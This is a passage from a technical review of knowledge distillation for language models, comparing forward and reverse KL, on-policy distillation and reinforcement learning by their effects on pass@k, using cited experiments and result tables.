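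Averaged over the three tasks, the Llama students scored between 71% and 73% with forward KL, whatever the prefix source or learning rate. With reverse KL they scored between 35% and 72%. The direction therefore had little effect on the best score a student could reach, but a large effect on how easily training went wrong. The medical questions show where the trouble was:

| | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
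|---|---|---|
| Student prefixes, forward KL | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Student prefixes, reverse KL | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Teacher prefixes, forward KL | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Teacher prefixes, reverse KL | 5.7% | 46.0% |

Reverse KL did slightly better than forward KL with student prefixes at both learning rates, but it almost failed with teacher prefixes at the lower learning rate.

To see how gradual this effect is, Piskorz and colleagues generated prefixes from mixtures of the two models, ranging from strongly weighted towards the teacher to strongly weighted towards the student. On Countdown, forward KL stayed above 80% across the whole range. Reverse KL did well at the lower learning rate when the mixture favoured the student, but got worse as the mixture shifted towards the teacher. They also prove that if the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights is bounded, a small change in the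 distribution of prefixes can change the forward-KL update only slightly. This guarantee doesn't extend to reverse KL, because its gradient can grow without limit.

Developers limit such spikes with gradient clipping, which scales down any update above a set size. When Piskorz and colleagues turned clipping off, reverse KL performed much worse, but forward KL remained effective.

Training with forward KL can still temporarily lead the student to write nearly random text, as happened on the science questions after 10 to 20 steps with student prefixes. The teacher's next-token probabilities on that text were also almost uniform, so the forward KL was low even though neither model was making useful predictions. Training then recovered from the beginning of the answer onwards, because once the student wrote sensible first words, the teacher could give useful guidance on the next ones.

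#### Coverage, harder puzzles and style

Piskorz and colleagues' results on repeated sampling are the most direct evidence that the direction itself affects how many problems a student can solve. On Countdown with three numbers and student prefixes, the two directions gave similar pass@1, but forward KL gave clearly higher pass@10. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Ten samples are too few to show what happens at the larger sampling budgets where models trained with reinforcement learning fall behind their base models.

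The prefix source mattered more for harder puzzles. Under either KL direction, students that had learned from their own text scored about 10 to 15 percentage points higher on four-number puzzles without further training. On a mathematics task with answers several times as long, student prefixes combined with reverse KL scored highest, although each setting was run only once. Reverse KL can therefore be a good choice when the student writes the text.

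The direction of the KL divergence had little effect on forgetting. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, with only modest differences between directions or prefix sources. The small effect of prefix source is surprising, because in the earlier experiments SFT on stored answers caused much more forgetting than training on fresh ones. One difference is that these students were trained to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which encourages less memorisation of the particular words in a stored answer.

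In another experiment, the teacher was told to reason in Spanish. Students switched to Spanish except when trained using reverse KL with student prefixes. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that when the student has begun in English, the teacher still gives English continuations a reasonable probability, so reverse KL lets the student match those and ignore the Spanish ones. Leaving out that part of the target is useful because the language has nothing to do with the answer.

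### Mixing the two directions

Since the two directions correct different mistakes, several methods combine them. Tang and Yang tested three on Qwen3-4B, all with student prefixes:

| | Withheld facts | Unseen trees |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| GKD, with Jensen–Shannon divergence | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| EOPD | 13.7% | 78.7% |
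| ToDi | 64.3% | 86.4% |

ToDi did best on both. In *ToDi*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues observe that forward KL raises the probability of tokens the student underestimates, while reverse KL lowers the probability of those it overestimates, so their method sets the balance between the two separately for each token in the vocabulary.

The other two mixtures behaved much like reverse KL, and their formulas suggest why. GKD is the method of Agarwal and colleagues, here with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. Writing m for that average, its gradient on a logit is

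½ · q(y) · [ log( q(y) / m(y) ) − KL(q ‖ m) ]

Like the reverse-KL gradient, this gradient contains the factor q(y), so it also vanishes for rare tokens. For the student that gives ten digits 10% each, the push on the right digit is only 0.11. A symmetric divergence can therefore still be poor for teaching rare answers.

EOPD, from *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, adds forward KL only where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. But its predictions are confident for facts it has learned, so the extra term is mostly inactive where it would help this student. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) proposes using only reverse KL and adapting the balance between its entropy term and the term that favours the teacher's likely tokens.

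### Do both directions lead to the same student?

These differences seem to contradict Wu and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that forward and reverse KL lead a language model to the same solution and differ only early in training. Besides their toy experiment, they proved that if the student can set every token's logit freely, the gradient of either divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

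They also compared the two directions on actual language models and found small differences. On the largest test set, a student with 1.1 billion parameters had a ROUGE-L score of 26.9 with forward KL and 27.9 with reverse KL. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference answer's wording the student reproduces in the same order. GPT-4 rated the variety of the student's answers at 5.2 out of 10 with forward KL and 5.3 with reverse KL, so reverse KL caused no visible narrowing.

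Adding the two losses in equal parts raised the ROUGE-L score to 30.5, and Wu and colleagues' own mixture, AKL, raised it to 31.1. AKL gives forward KL more weight when the student's errors are mostly on the teacher's likely tokens, and reverse KL more weight when they are mostly on the unlikely ones. But *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong and Chen, 2026) found that AKL scored below both plain forward KL and plain reverse KL at the default settings.

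Luong and Chen also found that the better direction can depend on the training temperature. Training divides both models' logits by the temperature, so a value above 1 flattens their probabilities. With student prefixes and a GPT-2 student of about 0.1 billion parameters, reverse KL scored an average ROUGE-L of 20.0 at the default temperature, against 17.0 for forward KL. With the best temperature for each, forward KL scored 21.2 and reverse KL 20.4. Because the temperature applies to both models, a student that matches its teacher at one temperature matches it at all of them. The reversal must therefore come from what an imperfect student learns in the available time. At very high temperatures, the two gradients become the same.

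Wu and colleagues' proof shows where training stops changing the student, but not how long it takes to get there. In a simulation from ICLR Blogposts' *On LLM Knowledge Distillation*, a student with two peaks learned to match a two-peaked target under either direction, taking about 100 steps with forward KL and about 350 with reverse KL. The gap can be far larger for an answer that the student almost never gives.

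Tang and Yang's experiment comes unusually close to the conditions of the proof, since each student started as a copy of the model from which its teacher was trained. The reverse KL did fall towards zero on the trees, but on the facts it levelled off well above zero, even after hundreds of visits to each table entry. The early difference therefore lasted for the whole run. Its pattern also fits Wu and colleagues' account of early training, in which forward KL fits very likely tokens first, since a fact that the teacher knows is a very likely token.

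*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects to the claim of equivalence because a much smaller student may never match its teacher. Still, Piskorz and colleagues' small students reached almost the same best accuracy under both directions. Wu and colleagues were right that a mode-seeking loss need not leave a language model with a single mode, but their average scores couldn't reveal worse performance confined to facts the student had never learned.

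## Can on-policy distillation, which uses reverse KL, still widen what a student can solve?

Like reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation trains on text the student writes and usually uses reverse KL, but its target is another model instead of a reweighted copy of the student. If reverse KL and student sampling were enough to narrow a model, on-policy distillation would narrow the student whatever the teacher, and pass@k at large k would never rise. One clear rise would therefore show that they are not enough. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the teacher may itself be narrow.

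### The training loop

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student samples answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer once and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. The program compares the two models' probabilities at each position, usually by reverse KL.
4. The program updates the student to reduce this divergence, treating the text as fixed. The updated student then writes the next batch.

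Nothing in this loop checks whether an answer is correct.

The version that needs the least compute compares the two models only on the token that the student sampled. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* why programs score each token separately. The full gradient of the reverse KL between whole answers would multiply each token's update by the sum of all later log ratios between the two models' probabilities, making the update very noisy. Doubling an answer's length multiplies the worst-case bound on the variance by 16, compared with 4 when each token is scored separately.

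Single-token scores also have weaknesses. In these experiments, most sampled tokens got a negative score, so learning depended on a few positive ones. When the student fell into a repetition loop, the teacher still gave the repeated words a high probability, because repetitive text is likely to continue repeating. Fu and colleagues therefore compared the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, still using reverse KL. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 28.2% to 41.7%, compared with 36.4% for the single-token version and 56.0% for the teacher. The results show that implementation matters, but they are all single-sample scores, so they don't show whether the student can solve a wider range of problems.

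### Qwen's comparison with reinforcement learning

In its Qwen3 technical report, Qwen (2025) trained smaller models on text written by larger ones, then compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from the same checkpoint. Reinforcement learning left pass@64 unchanged, while on-policy distillation raised it and also gave a higher pass@1. Qwen reports that distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training used for its largest models, which includes two rounds of reinforcement learning.

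The teachers, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, had been through that four-stage training. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore still widen what a smaller student can solve.

This is good evidence against a strong version of the reverse-KL explanation, but it has gaps. Qwen says the loss minimises "the KL divergence" between student and teacher but doesn't give the direction. The tests, AIME24 and AIME25, are also small enough that a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Qwen drew 64 answers per problem, which may be too few, because in some experiments models trained with reinforcement learning fell behind their base models only after more than 64 samples.

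### Eight pairs and up to 1,024 samples

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*. They used eight student-teacher pairs: four in mathematics, two in programming and two in factual questions. Each subject had four benchmarks. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem in mathematics and factual questions, and up to 512 or 128 in programming.

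The students were Qwen3-1.7B-Base (which was only pretrained), Qwen3-1.7B (its post-trained version) and R1-Distill-1.5B (which DeepSeek distilled from R1). Most of the teachers were trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks. "Teacher's lead" is the teacher's pass@k minus the student's before distillation, at the largest k.

| Student | Teacher | Change in pass@1 | Teacher's lead at largest k | Student's pass@k at largest k |
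|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO | +7.8 | 10.0 | 73.3% → 65.4% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | +5.1 | 5.8 | 87.5% → 83.5% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-DS-1.5B | +15.3 | −1.7 | 87.5% → 85.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +27.6 | 12.7 | 79.2% → 83.5% |
| **Programming** | | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +2.3 | 15.3 | 52.3% → 59.5% |
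| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Code | +6.1 | 22.9 | 52.3% → 70.1% |
| **Facts** | | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-RL-RAR | +1.0 | 17.6 | 29.1% → 38.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SESA-8B-search | +1.2 | 19.5 | 29.1% → 37.6% |

Pass@1 rose in all eight pairs. At the largest k, five students improved and three got worse. When Ge and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second set of training prompts, the same five improved and the same three got worse.

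On the programming and factual benchmarks, pass@k at the largest k rose above the original student's in all 16 combinations of pair and benchmark, with both training sets. On the mathematics benchmarks, however, it fell below the original student's in 10 of 16 combinations with the first training set and 12 of 16 with the second.

The gains in programming show that reverse KL does not always narrow a model. With Qwen3-4B-RL-Code as the teacher, the student's lead over its original version on the programming benchmark MBPP+ grew from 2.3 points at k = 1 to 18.8 at k = 512. At k = 512, the student solved 80.2% of the problems, compared with 77.5% for its teacher.

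#### How large are the losses in mathematics?

Some of the mathematics losses are tiny. In five of the ten reversals with the first training set, the distilled model solved only one problem fewer than the original. R1-Distill-1.5B, for example, solved one problem fewer on each of the three AIME sets after distillation from the JustRL teacher. Ge and colleagues also repeated the AIME24 evaluation four times for this student, before and after distillation from each of its two teachers. At k = 1,024, the distilled versions often tied with the original. At k = 512, where the estimate is less sensitive to chance, both distilled versions scored lower than the original in all four repetitions, by about two points on average.

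The losses of Qwen3-1.7B-Base are harder to dismiss. On AIME24, its pass@1 rose from 4.2% to 12.0%, but its pass@1,024 fell from 70.0% to 53.3%, a loss of five problems out of 30. The original model overtook the distilled one between k = 32 and k = 64. On AIME25, the crossover came between k = 128 and k = 256, so a test on that benchmark that stopped at 64 samples would have shown only improvement.

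The teacher's own performance explains some of these reversals. In two of the ten, the teacher solved fewer problems at k = 1,024 than the original student, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have done worse than that student. In the other eight, the teacher did at least as well as the original student, so the losses must come from an incomplete match to the teacher or from chance.

#### Subject, student or teacher?

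We can't tell from these results whether the subject or the student explains why some pairs improved and others got worse. Every programming and fact pair used Qwen3-1.7B, which also improved on average in mathematics. The three pairs that got worse used the other two students.

The size of the teacher's lead fits the results just as well. All five students whose teachers led by more than 12 points at the largest k improved, and the three whose teachers had smaller leads got worse. We would expect this if the outcome depends largely on the target, because a teacher with a big lead leaves room for large gains, which can outweigh the damage that training does elsewhere. But the pattern comes from only eight pairs, which is too few to test this explanation.

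On-policy distillation can also make a student's answers either more or less varied. Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, rose by 5 to 8 points in the four mathematics cases that Ge and colleagues tested, meaning the answers became less varied. It fell in all eight programming and fact cases, by up to 12 points.

### How a better teacher can make a student worse

When a teacher beats the student on every problem, matching the teacher exactly would raise the student's pass@k at every k. Before the student reaches that point, its pass@k may not improve for some values of k. Ge and colleagues prove this using an example with two problems that each have three possible answers.

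On the first problem, the student is correct 30% of the time and the teacher 50%. On the second, both are almost always wrong:

| Second problem | Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.1% | 89.9% | 10.0% |
| Teacher | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

The student's biggest mistake on the second problem is giving answer C a hundred times as often as the teacher does. Reverse KL corrects this by lowering C's logit and raising B's by almost the same amount, and it hardly changes the correct answer's logit. After the softmax, B's gain in probability comes from both of the other answers, so the correct answer becomes less likely even though the teacher gives it twice as often as the student does.

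After one small step, the student's success rate rises from 30% to 30.6% on the first problem and falls from 0.1% to 0.097% on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 15.1% to 15.3%, but average pass@1,024 falls from 82.1% to 81.4%, because the student is almost certain to solve the first problem within 1,024 attempts both before and after the step, so only the second problem affects the change. The reverse KL falls on both problems, so the training objective improves even though pass@1,024 gets worse.

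If the teacher still succeeds 0.2% of the time but splits the remaining probability between B and C in the same proportions as the student, the student's chance of giving the correct answer rises from the first step. We therefore can't predict from teacher and student accuracy alone whether a problem will get easier for the student, because that also depends on how the teacher distributes probability among the wrong answers.

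The example uses reverse KL, but forward KL fails in the same way. With the same step size, forward KL lowers the success rate on the second problem from 0.1% to 0.099%, and average pass@1,024 from 82.1% to 81.9%. The drop is about a quarter as large as with reverse KL, so the direction does affect its size.

#### The forward-KL run

Ge and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four variants of on-policy distillation. One used only forward KL, and another, EOPD, mixed forward and reverse KL. The other two changed the training signal. ExOPD extrapolates beyond the teacher's preferences, and Direct-OPD uses the difference between the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning. The standard version and all four variants raised pass@1 on all four mathematics benchmarks, but several of the five had a lower pass@k than the original student at k = 1,024.

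This comparison could have been the most direct test of the KL direction at a large k, but it doesn't settle the question. Ge and colleagues plot the forward-KL results without giving the numbers. The forward-KL run also had three times the learning rate of standard on-policy distillation and limited training answers to 4,096 tokens instead of 7,168.

The two runs also compared different tokens. The standard version used the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, while the forward-KL version used the teacher's. If the teacher prefers a token that the student ranks 50th, the standard loss leaves it out. This omission could easily limit what the student learns, and a developer could fix it without changing the direction of the KL.

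### Why fact scores can rise when new facts don't transfer

The gains on factual questions seem to conflict with Tang and Yang's experiment, in which reverse-KL distillation taught students few of the facts withheld from them. The pass@k curves suggest an explanation, since the student gained much more at large k than at k = 1. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, distillation from Qwen3-8B-RL-RAR raised the student's pass@1 from 21.1% to 22.4%, about 6% of the way to the teacher's 41.9%. It raised pass@1,024 from 51.0% to 58.5%, about 31% of the way to the teacher's 75.0%.

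When k is large, pass@k is sensitive to small changes in the probability of rare answers. If a student gives the right name once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@1,024 on that question is about 10%. If distillation raises this to once in 1,000, pass@1,024 rises to 64%, while pass@1 rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which a user asking the question once would not notice.

The kind of fact also matters. Qwen3-1.7B may have seen many of the benchmark facts in pretraining without being able to recall them reliably. A teacher can then make an answer the student has partly learned more likely. Tang and Yang invented their facts, so the student could not have learned them in pretraining.

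Part of the gain may also come from wider guessing rather than new knowledge. The students' answers became more varied on both of the fact benchmarks where Ge and colleagues measured variety, and a student that tries more plausible names is more likely to hit the right one in 1,024 attempts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the student's pass@1 fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, while its pass@1,024 rose from 25% to 32%, which is consistent with wider guessing.

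### Does the student learn from its teacher at all?

Researchers disagree about how much of the teacher's ability on-policy distillation transfers. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered only three of the mathematics pairs, Ge and colleagues called it "illusory distillation" and argued that the student mostly becomes better at reaching solutions it could already find.

The evidence came from distilling the Skywork teacher into R1-Distill-1.5B. The original student assigned higher probability to the distilled student's solutions than to its own or the teacher's. On one problem, the number of correct answers rose from 221 to 893 out of 1,024, but the student used the same factorisation before and after distillation.

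This shows that distillation sharpened what this student already did, but it doesn't rule out that the student also learned something new. A model that becomes more consistent produces more typical text, as sampling at a low temperature does. The comparison covered only 16 problems, and the pair was one of the three in which pass@1,024 fell. Tang and Yang's students learned to solve branching trees that they had almost never solved before, which is hard to describe as sharpening. The later version of the paper, which includes the programming and fact pairs, describes losses at large k as possible but not inevitable.

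Ge and colleagues also mention an analysis by Yaxuan Li and others (April 2026), which found that on-policy distillation succeeds only if the teacher's behaviour is compatible with the student's and the teacher has abilities the student lacks.

#### Why the stronger teacher can be the worse one

The two teachers of R1-Distill-1.5B show why a teacher's compatibility with its student matters. Skywork was the stronger model, with a pass@1 over five mathematics benchmarks of 73.8%, against 61.8% for JustRL. But the student gained 15.3 points from JustRL and only 5.1 from Skywork. JustRL was built from the same model as the student, so its solutions were probably more like the student's.

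To explain such cases, Ge and colleagues analyse a student that can change only how often it is correct. It can't change how it writes its correct answers or its wrong ones. Write a for the student's success rate after distillation and t for the teacher's. Reverse KL is lowest when

log [ a / (1 − a) ] = log [ t / (1 − t) ] − (d₊ − d₋)

Here d₊ is the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over correct answers, and d₋ is the same for wrong answers. If d₊ is larger than d₋, the student ends up less accurate than the teacher.

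For example, suppose the student is correct 10% of the time and the teacher 90%. If d₊ and d₋ are equal, the student's best success rate is also 90%. If d₊ is larger by 3 nats, that rate falls to 31%, and if it is larger by 5 nats, the rate falls to 5.7%, which is worse than before training. In solutions of several thousand tokens, a difference of 5 nats could come from style alone.

The direction of the KL matters a great deal in this model. Under forward KL, the differences in style add a constant that doesn't depend on the student's success rate, so the optimum is always the teacher's 90%. This case is idealised, because a real student can also learn the teacher's style. But when it can't, reverse KL may lead the student to give fewer correct answers in order to avoid text that the teacher would be unlikely to write.

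Ge and colleagues turned this idea into a score for choosing between two teachers. It compares how strongly each teacher favors the student's correct answers over its wrong ones, and gives more weight to the problems that matter at the chosen k. In 177 comparisons, choosing by this score identified the teacher that produced the better student 83.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for choosing the teacher with the higher pass@k.

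Much of that advantage came from the JustRL and Skywork comparison, in which the teacher's own pass@k was right less than 5% of the time. The score also did less well when Ge and colleagues accounted for sampling error. Among the 102 comparisons with a clearly better student, it identified that student with confidence in 42, while the teacher's pass@k did so in 61. Both the teacher's preferences among the student's existing answers and the teacher's own ability therefore matter.

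### When no student can match the teacher

In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) study how well distillation can work in theory when the student may be unable to represent its teacher. They assume a fixed list of possible students and ask how many sampled answers are needed to find one whose reverse KL to the teacher is close to the lowest on the list.

If the teacher's full next-token probabilities are available, text generated by the teacher is as useful for training as text generated by the student, up to constant factors. If only the probability of the generated token is available, training on student-generated text can require far more samples. A student that never generates the teacher's most likely token gets no information about that token, whereas teacher-generated text tends to include it. So even when the goal is to minimise reverse KL, the training text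 doesn't have to come from the student.

Liu and colleagues reach their guarantee with a specially designed training objective rather than the usual token-by-token loss, so their result may not contradict that of Piskorz and colleagues, whose students sometimes failed badly when trained with reverse KL on teacher-written text.

They also show how training with that usual loss can favor the wrong student. Suppose a bad student reaches a prefix in half its answers, while a good student reaches it once in a million. At that prefix, the good student's divergence from the teacher is 20 nats and the bad student's is 5. On text written by the bad student, the prefix adds an average of 10 nats to the good student's loss and only 2.5 to the bad student's, so training may keep the bad one. On text written by the good student, the prefix would add only 0.00002 nats to the good student's loss.

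The remedy is to give less weight to prefixes that a candidate would rarely write. In this example, the weight would be 0.000002, which reduces the good student's penalty from 10 nats to 0.00002. Changing the direction of the KL doesn't solve this problem, because the proof that the usual loss can fail also covers forward KL and mixtures of the two directions, as long as training evaluates students on stored text from earlier students.

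Even the best guarantee of this kind barely constrains pass@k at large k. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and the student solves it only once in a million attempts but otherwise matches the teacher. The student's reverse KL is about 0.01 nats and its forward KL about 0.08, so it is very close to the teacher by either measure. But its pass@1,024 is 0.1%, while the teacher's is almost 100%.

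## Does the gain from distillation come from the teacher or from the loss?

Only distillation has a teacher. R1's solutions may contain methods and facts that a small student has never used, so learning from them could let it solve more problems whatever loss it minimises. In RLVR, the student learns only which of its own answers are correct. If this explanation is right, the direction of the KL divergence matters much less than what the training text contains. The teacher would also explain why Qwen's on-policy distillation raised pass@64 when reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint did not.

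To separate the two explanations, we need a method that minimises forward KL without a teacher.

### Training a student on its own correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the base model's own answers is such a method. Its target is the base model's answer distribution, conditioned on the answer being correct. RLVR with a KL penalty approaches the same target as the penalty weight β goes to zero.

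If the gain comes from the direction of the KL, this training should widen what the student can solve, as distillation from R1 did, but it should not if the gain comes from the teacher.

The checker supplies information only about which answers are correct. If the student's correct solutions use factoring nine times as often as the quadratic formula, the target keeps that ratio, whereas a teacher could reverse it.

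Sampling also produces more training examples from easy problems. With 192 samples per problem, one that the student solves 90% of the time supplies about 173 examples, while one that it solves 1% of the time supplies about two and has a 15% chance of supplying none.

#### A direct test with few problems left to gain

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, came close to running this experiment. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 problems, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or SFT on correct answers that the base model had produced before training. In each problem, the model has to apply several filters and transformations to a range of integers and then compute a number such as the median of what remains. The table gives the range of results over three sets of training problems, with three runs for each combination. The average success rate comes from 300 test problems and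 pass@k from the first 100 of them.

| | Average success rate | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| SFT on its own correct answers | 51.2–54.4% | 83.0–84.9% | 94.0–96.3% |
| GRPO | 70.1–77.1% | 87.4–92.7% | 95.7–96.7% |

Forward KL didn't widen the student's range at k = 64, where it scored about the same as GRPO. But the base model had already solved 98 of the 100 problems, so the test could show a loss but had little room to show a gain. The losses were also small enough to be due to chance.

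The SFT students also learned little. When they always chose the most likely token, they solved between 66% and 70% of the test problems, compared with 67% for the base model and 74% to 79% for GRPO. Rewarding the base model for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised its average success rate to 60.3%, higher than SFT did. Much of the gain from SFT may therefore come from better formatting. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed-difficulty training set but supplied only 7% of the SFT examples.

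Sampling new answers helped somewhat. Three rounds of SFT, with new answers for the second and third, recovered about 30% of GRPO's advantage in accuracy. Pass@64 was 96.7%, still no higher than the base model's.

#### Learning only from successes, or only from failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran a larger test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 7,500 mathematics problems. One version, which they compare to SFT, trained only on correct answers just sampled from the current student. Another used only the wrong answers and made them less likely.

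| | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2% | 96.9% | 41.0% | 100.0% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 61.7% | 97.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 62.6% | 92.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 60.9% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

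Training the student on its own successes narrowed what it could do more than GRPO did. The drop was only one problem on AIME 2025 but nearly six percentage points on MATH.

The difference between the last two rows can't come from the direction of the KL or from the target. If c is the student's probability of answering correctly, the first version maximises c and the second minimises 1 − c, so both follow the same gradient. The different results must come from estimating that gradient with a limited number of samples, or from details such as how the program averages over answers.

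Sampling matters for the student that factors correctly 9% of the time and uses the formula correctly 1% of the time. If each answer has its own logit, the average push on the formula's logit is 0.009 per sample whether training uses only correct answers or only wrong ones. With only correct answers, this average comes from +0.99 in one sample out of 100 and −0.01 in nine others. With only wrong answers, it comes from +0.01 in 90 samples out of 100. A group of eight samples misses the formula 92% of the time. In those groups, if the wrong answers are spread thinly over many options, an update on factoring alone makes the formula less likely, while an update on wrong answers makes it slightly more likely.

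Zhu, Xia and colleagues give a similar explanation at the level of single tokens. Reinforcing a correct answer lowers the probability of every alternative to each of its tokens, including alternatives that would also have led to a correct answer. Penalising a wrong answer moves probability from its tokens to their alternatives, in proportion to the alternatives' existing probabilities.

Other experiments show that self-training doesn't always narrow a model. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), repeated self-training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not lower pass@k on GSM8K when answers were checked against the true ones. Pass@k did fall when a larger model judged the answers, because the student became confident in mistakes that the judge had accepted. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that rejection sampling on 5,000 verified programs lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@1 but clearly raised its pass@10. In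 *Progress or Regress?* (2024), however, each further round of self-training made both correct and incorrect answers less varied.

These results give little support to the idea that forward KL by itself widens what a model can do. But they don't perfectly isolate the effect of the KL direction, because GRPO also learns from wrong answers and keeps sampling new answers.

### What does the teacher's text have to contain?

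In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) asked why distillation raises pass@k at large k but RLVR does not. They call the average success rate "accuracy" and pass@k at large k "capability". Most of their reported results are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from which they sampled 256 answers to each mathematics problem.

RLVR raised this model's accuracy on 500 test questions from 60.6% to 74.2%, but pass@256 stayed at about 97%. Accuracy improved mainly on questions of moderate difficulty. Among the training questions, the success rate rose by 37 percentage points on those the base model had answered correctly 65 to 128 times in 256 attempts, but by only 0.6 points on those it had answered correctly one to four times. Kim and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's groups of sampled answers, which seldom include a correct answer to a hard question, and suggest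 that updates on easier questions can damage performance on the hard ones.

The evidence for that damage is weaker than the evidence for the uneven gains. The RLVR model failed every attempt at three of the 18 test questions that the base model had solved one to four times. But if those 18 questions were split evenly among one, two, three and four successes, we would expect two or three to drop to zero by chance, even without training.

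#### Two kinds of distillation

Kim and colleagues compared two distilled versions of the same model to find out what distillation adds. DeepSeek had trained one on 800,000 answers from R1. Kim and colleagues trained the other only on QwQ-32B's correct answers to questions the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that these answers would pass on the teacher's reasoning patterns without adding knowledge.

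Both models became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's clearly solved more problems than the base model. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which didn't improve even with 512 samples. The other model beat the base model at small k, but its lead disappeared as k increased. Of the same 18 hard questions, it never solved seven, compared with two for DeepSeek's model.

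Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises capability only when it introduces new knowledge. Their comparison shows that forward KL on a strong teacher's text is not enough, because both models were trained with it. But it doesn't show that new knowledge made the difference. Their filter removed only about 200 of the 7,500 training questions, because the base model had solved 97% of them at least once. A student can also learn a new fact from a solution to a problem it could already solve another way. The larger difference is that one student saw 800,000 answers and the other saw fewer than 30,000, from a different teacher.

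#### Reinforcement learning can produce the better text

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the student and the loss the same and changed only where the correct answers came from. SFT on the base model's own correct answers raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%. SFT on correct answers from the RLVR-trained version raised it to 74.2%, close to the 74.8% that RLVR reached. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 3.8 points from its own correct answers and 9.6 from those of its RLVR-trained version.

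So the better text doesn't need to come from a larger or more knowledgeable model. RLVR produced answers that were more useful for training, and SFT on those answers transferred nearly all of the gain. Kim and colleagues say these answers were absent from the base model's distribution, but they may just have been rare. The team measured only accuracy here, so we don't know what happened to pass@k.

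The teacher's text also doesn't have to end in a correct answer. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes SFT on 19,000 R1 responses that all had wrong final answers. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model scored 31.67 points higher on AIME24 than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which scored 10%. Training on the same number of correct responses added only another 5 to 10 points across the benchmarks. R1's wrong responses still contain useful steps, checks and changes of approach that the student can learn.

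### DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison

The best-known comparison between the two methods dates from January 2025. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists the results:

| | AIME24, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@1 |
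|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |

DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on large-scale reinforcement learning "may not even achieve the performance of distillation" (quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026).

The gap on AIME24 is too large to be noise in the scoring. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the distilled model repeatedly and got scores between 60% and 80%, with an average of about 70%. Some of the gap came from the reinforcement learning recipe. In *DAPO* (2025), a basic version of GRPO brought the same base model to 30%, and an improved recipe reached 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used. That was still more than 20 points below the distilled model.

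But this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME24, and much of R1's own ability came from reinforcement learning on a far larger model. Distillation gave the student the results of that training, while the other copy had to find good solutions by itself. The two methods can also be combined. Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which added reinforcement learning to the distilled model, reached 79.7%. All these scores are pass@1, so they show that distillation made the student more accurate, but not whether it could solve a wider range of problems with many attempts.

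### How much difference remains when the data match?

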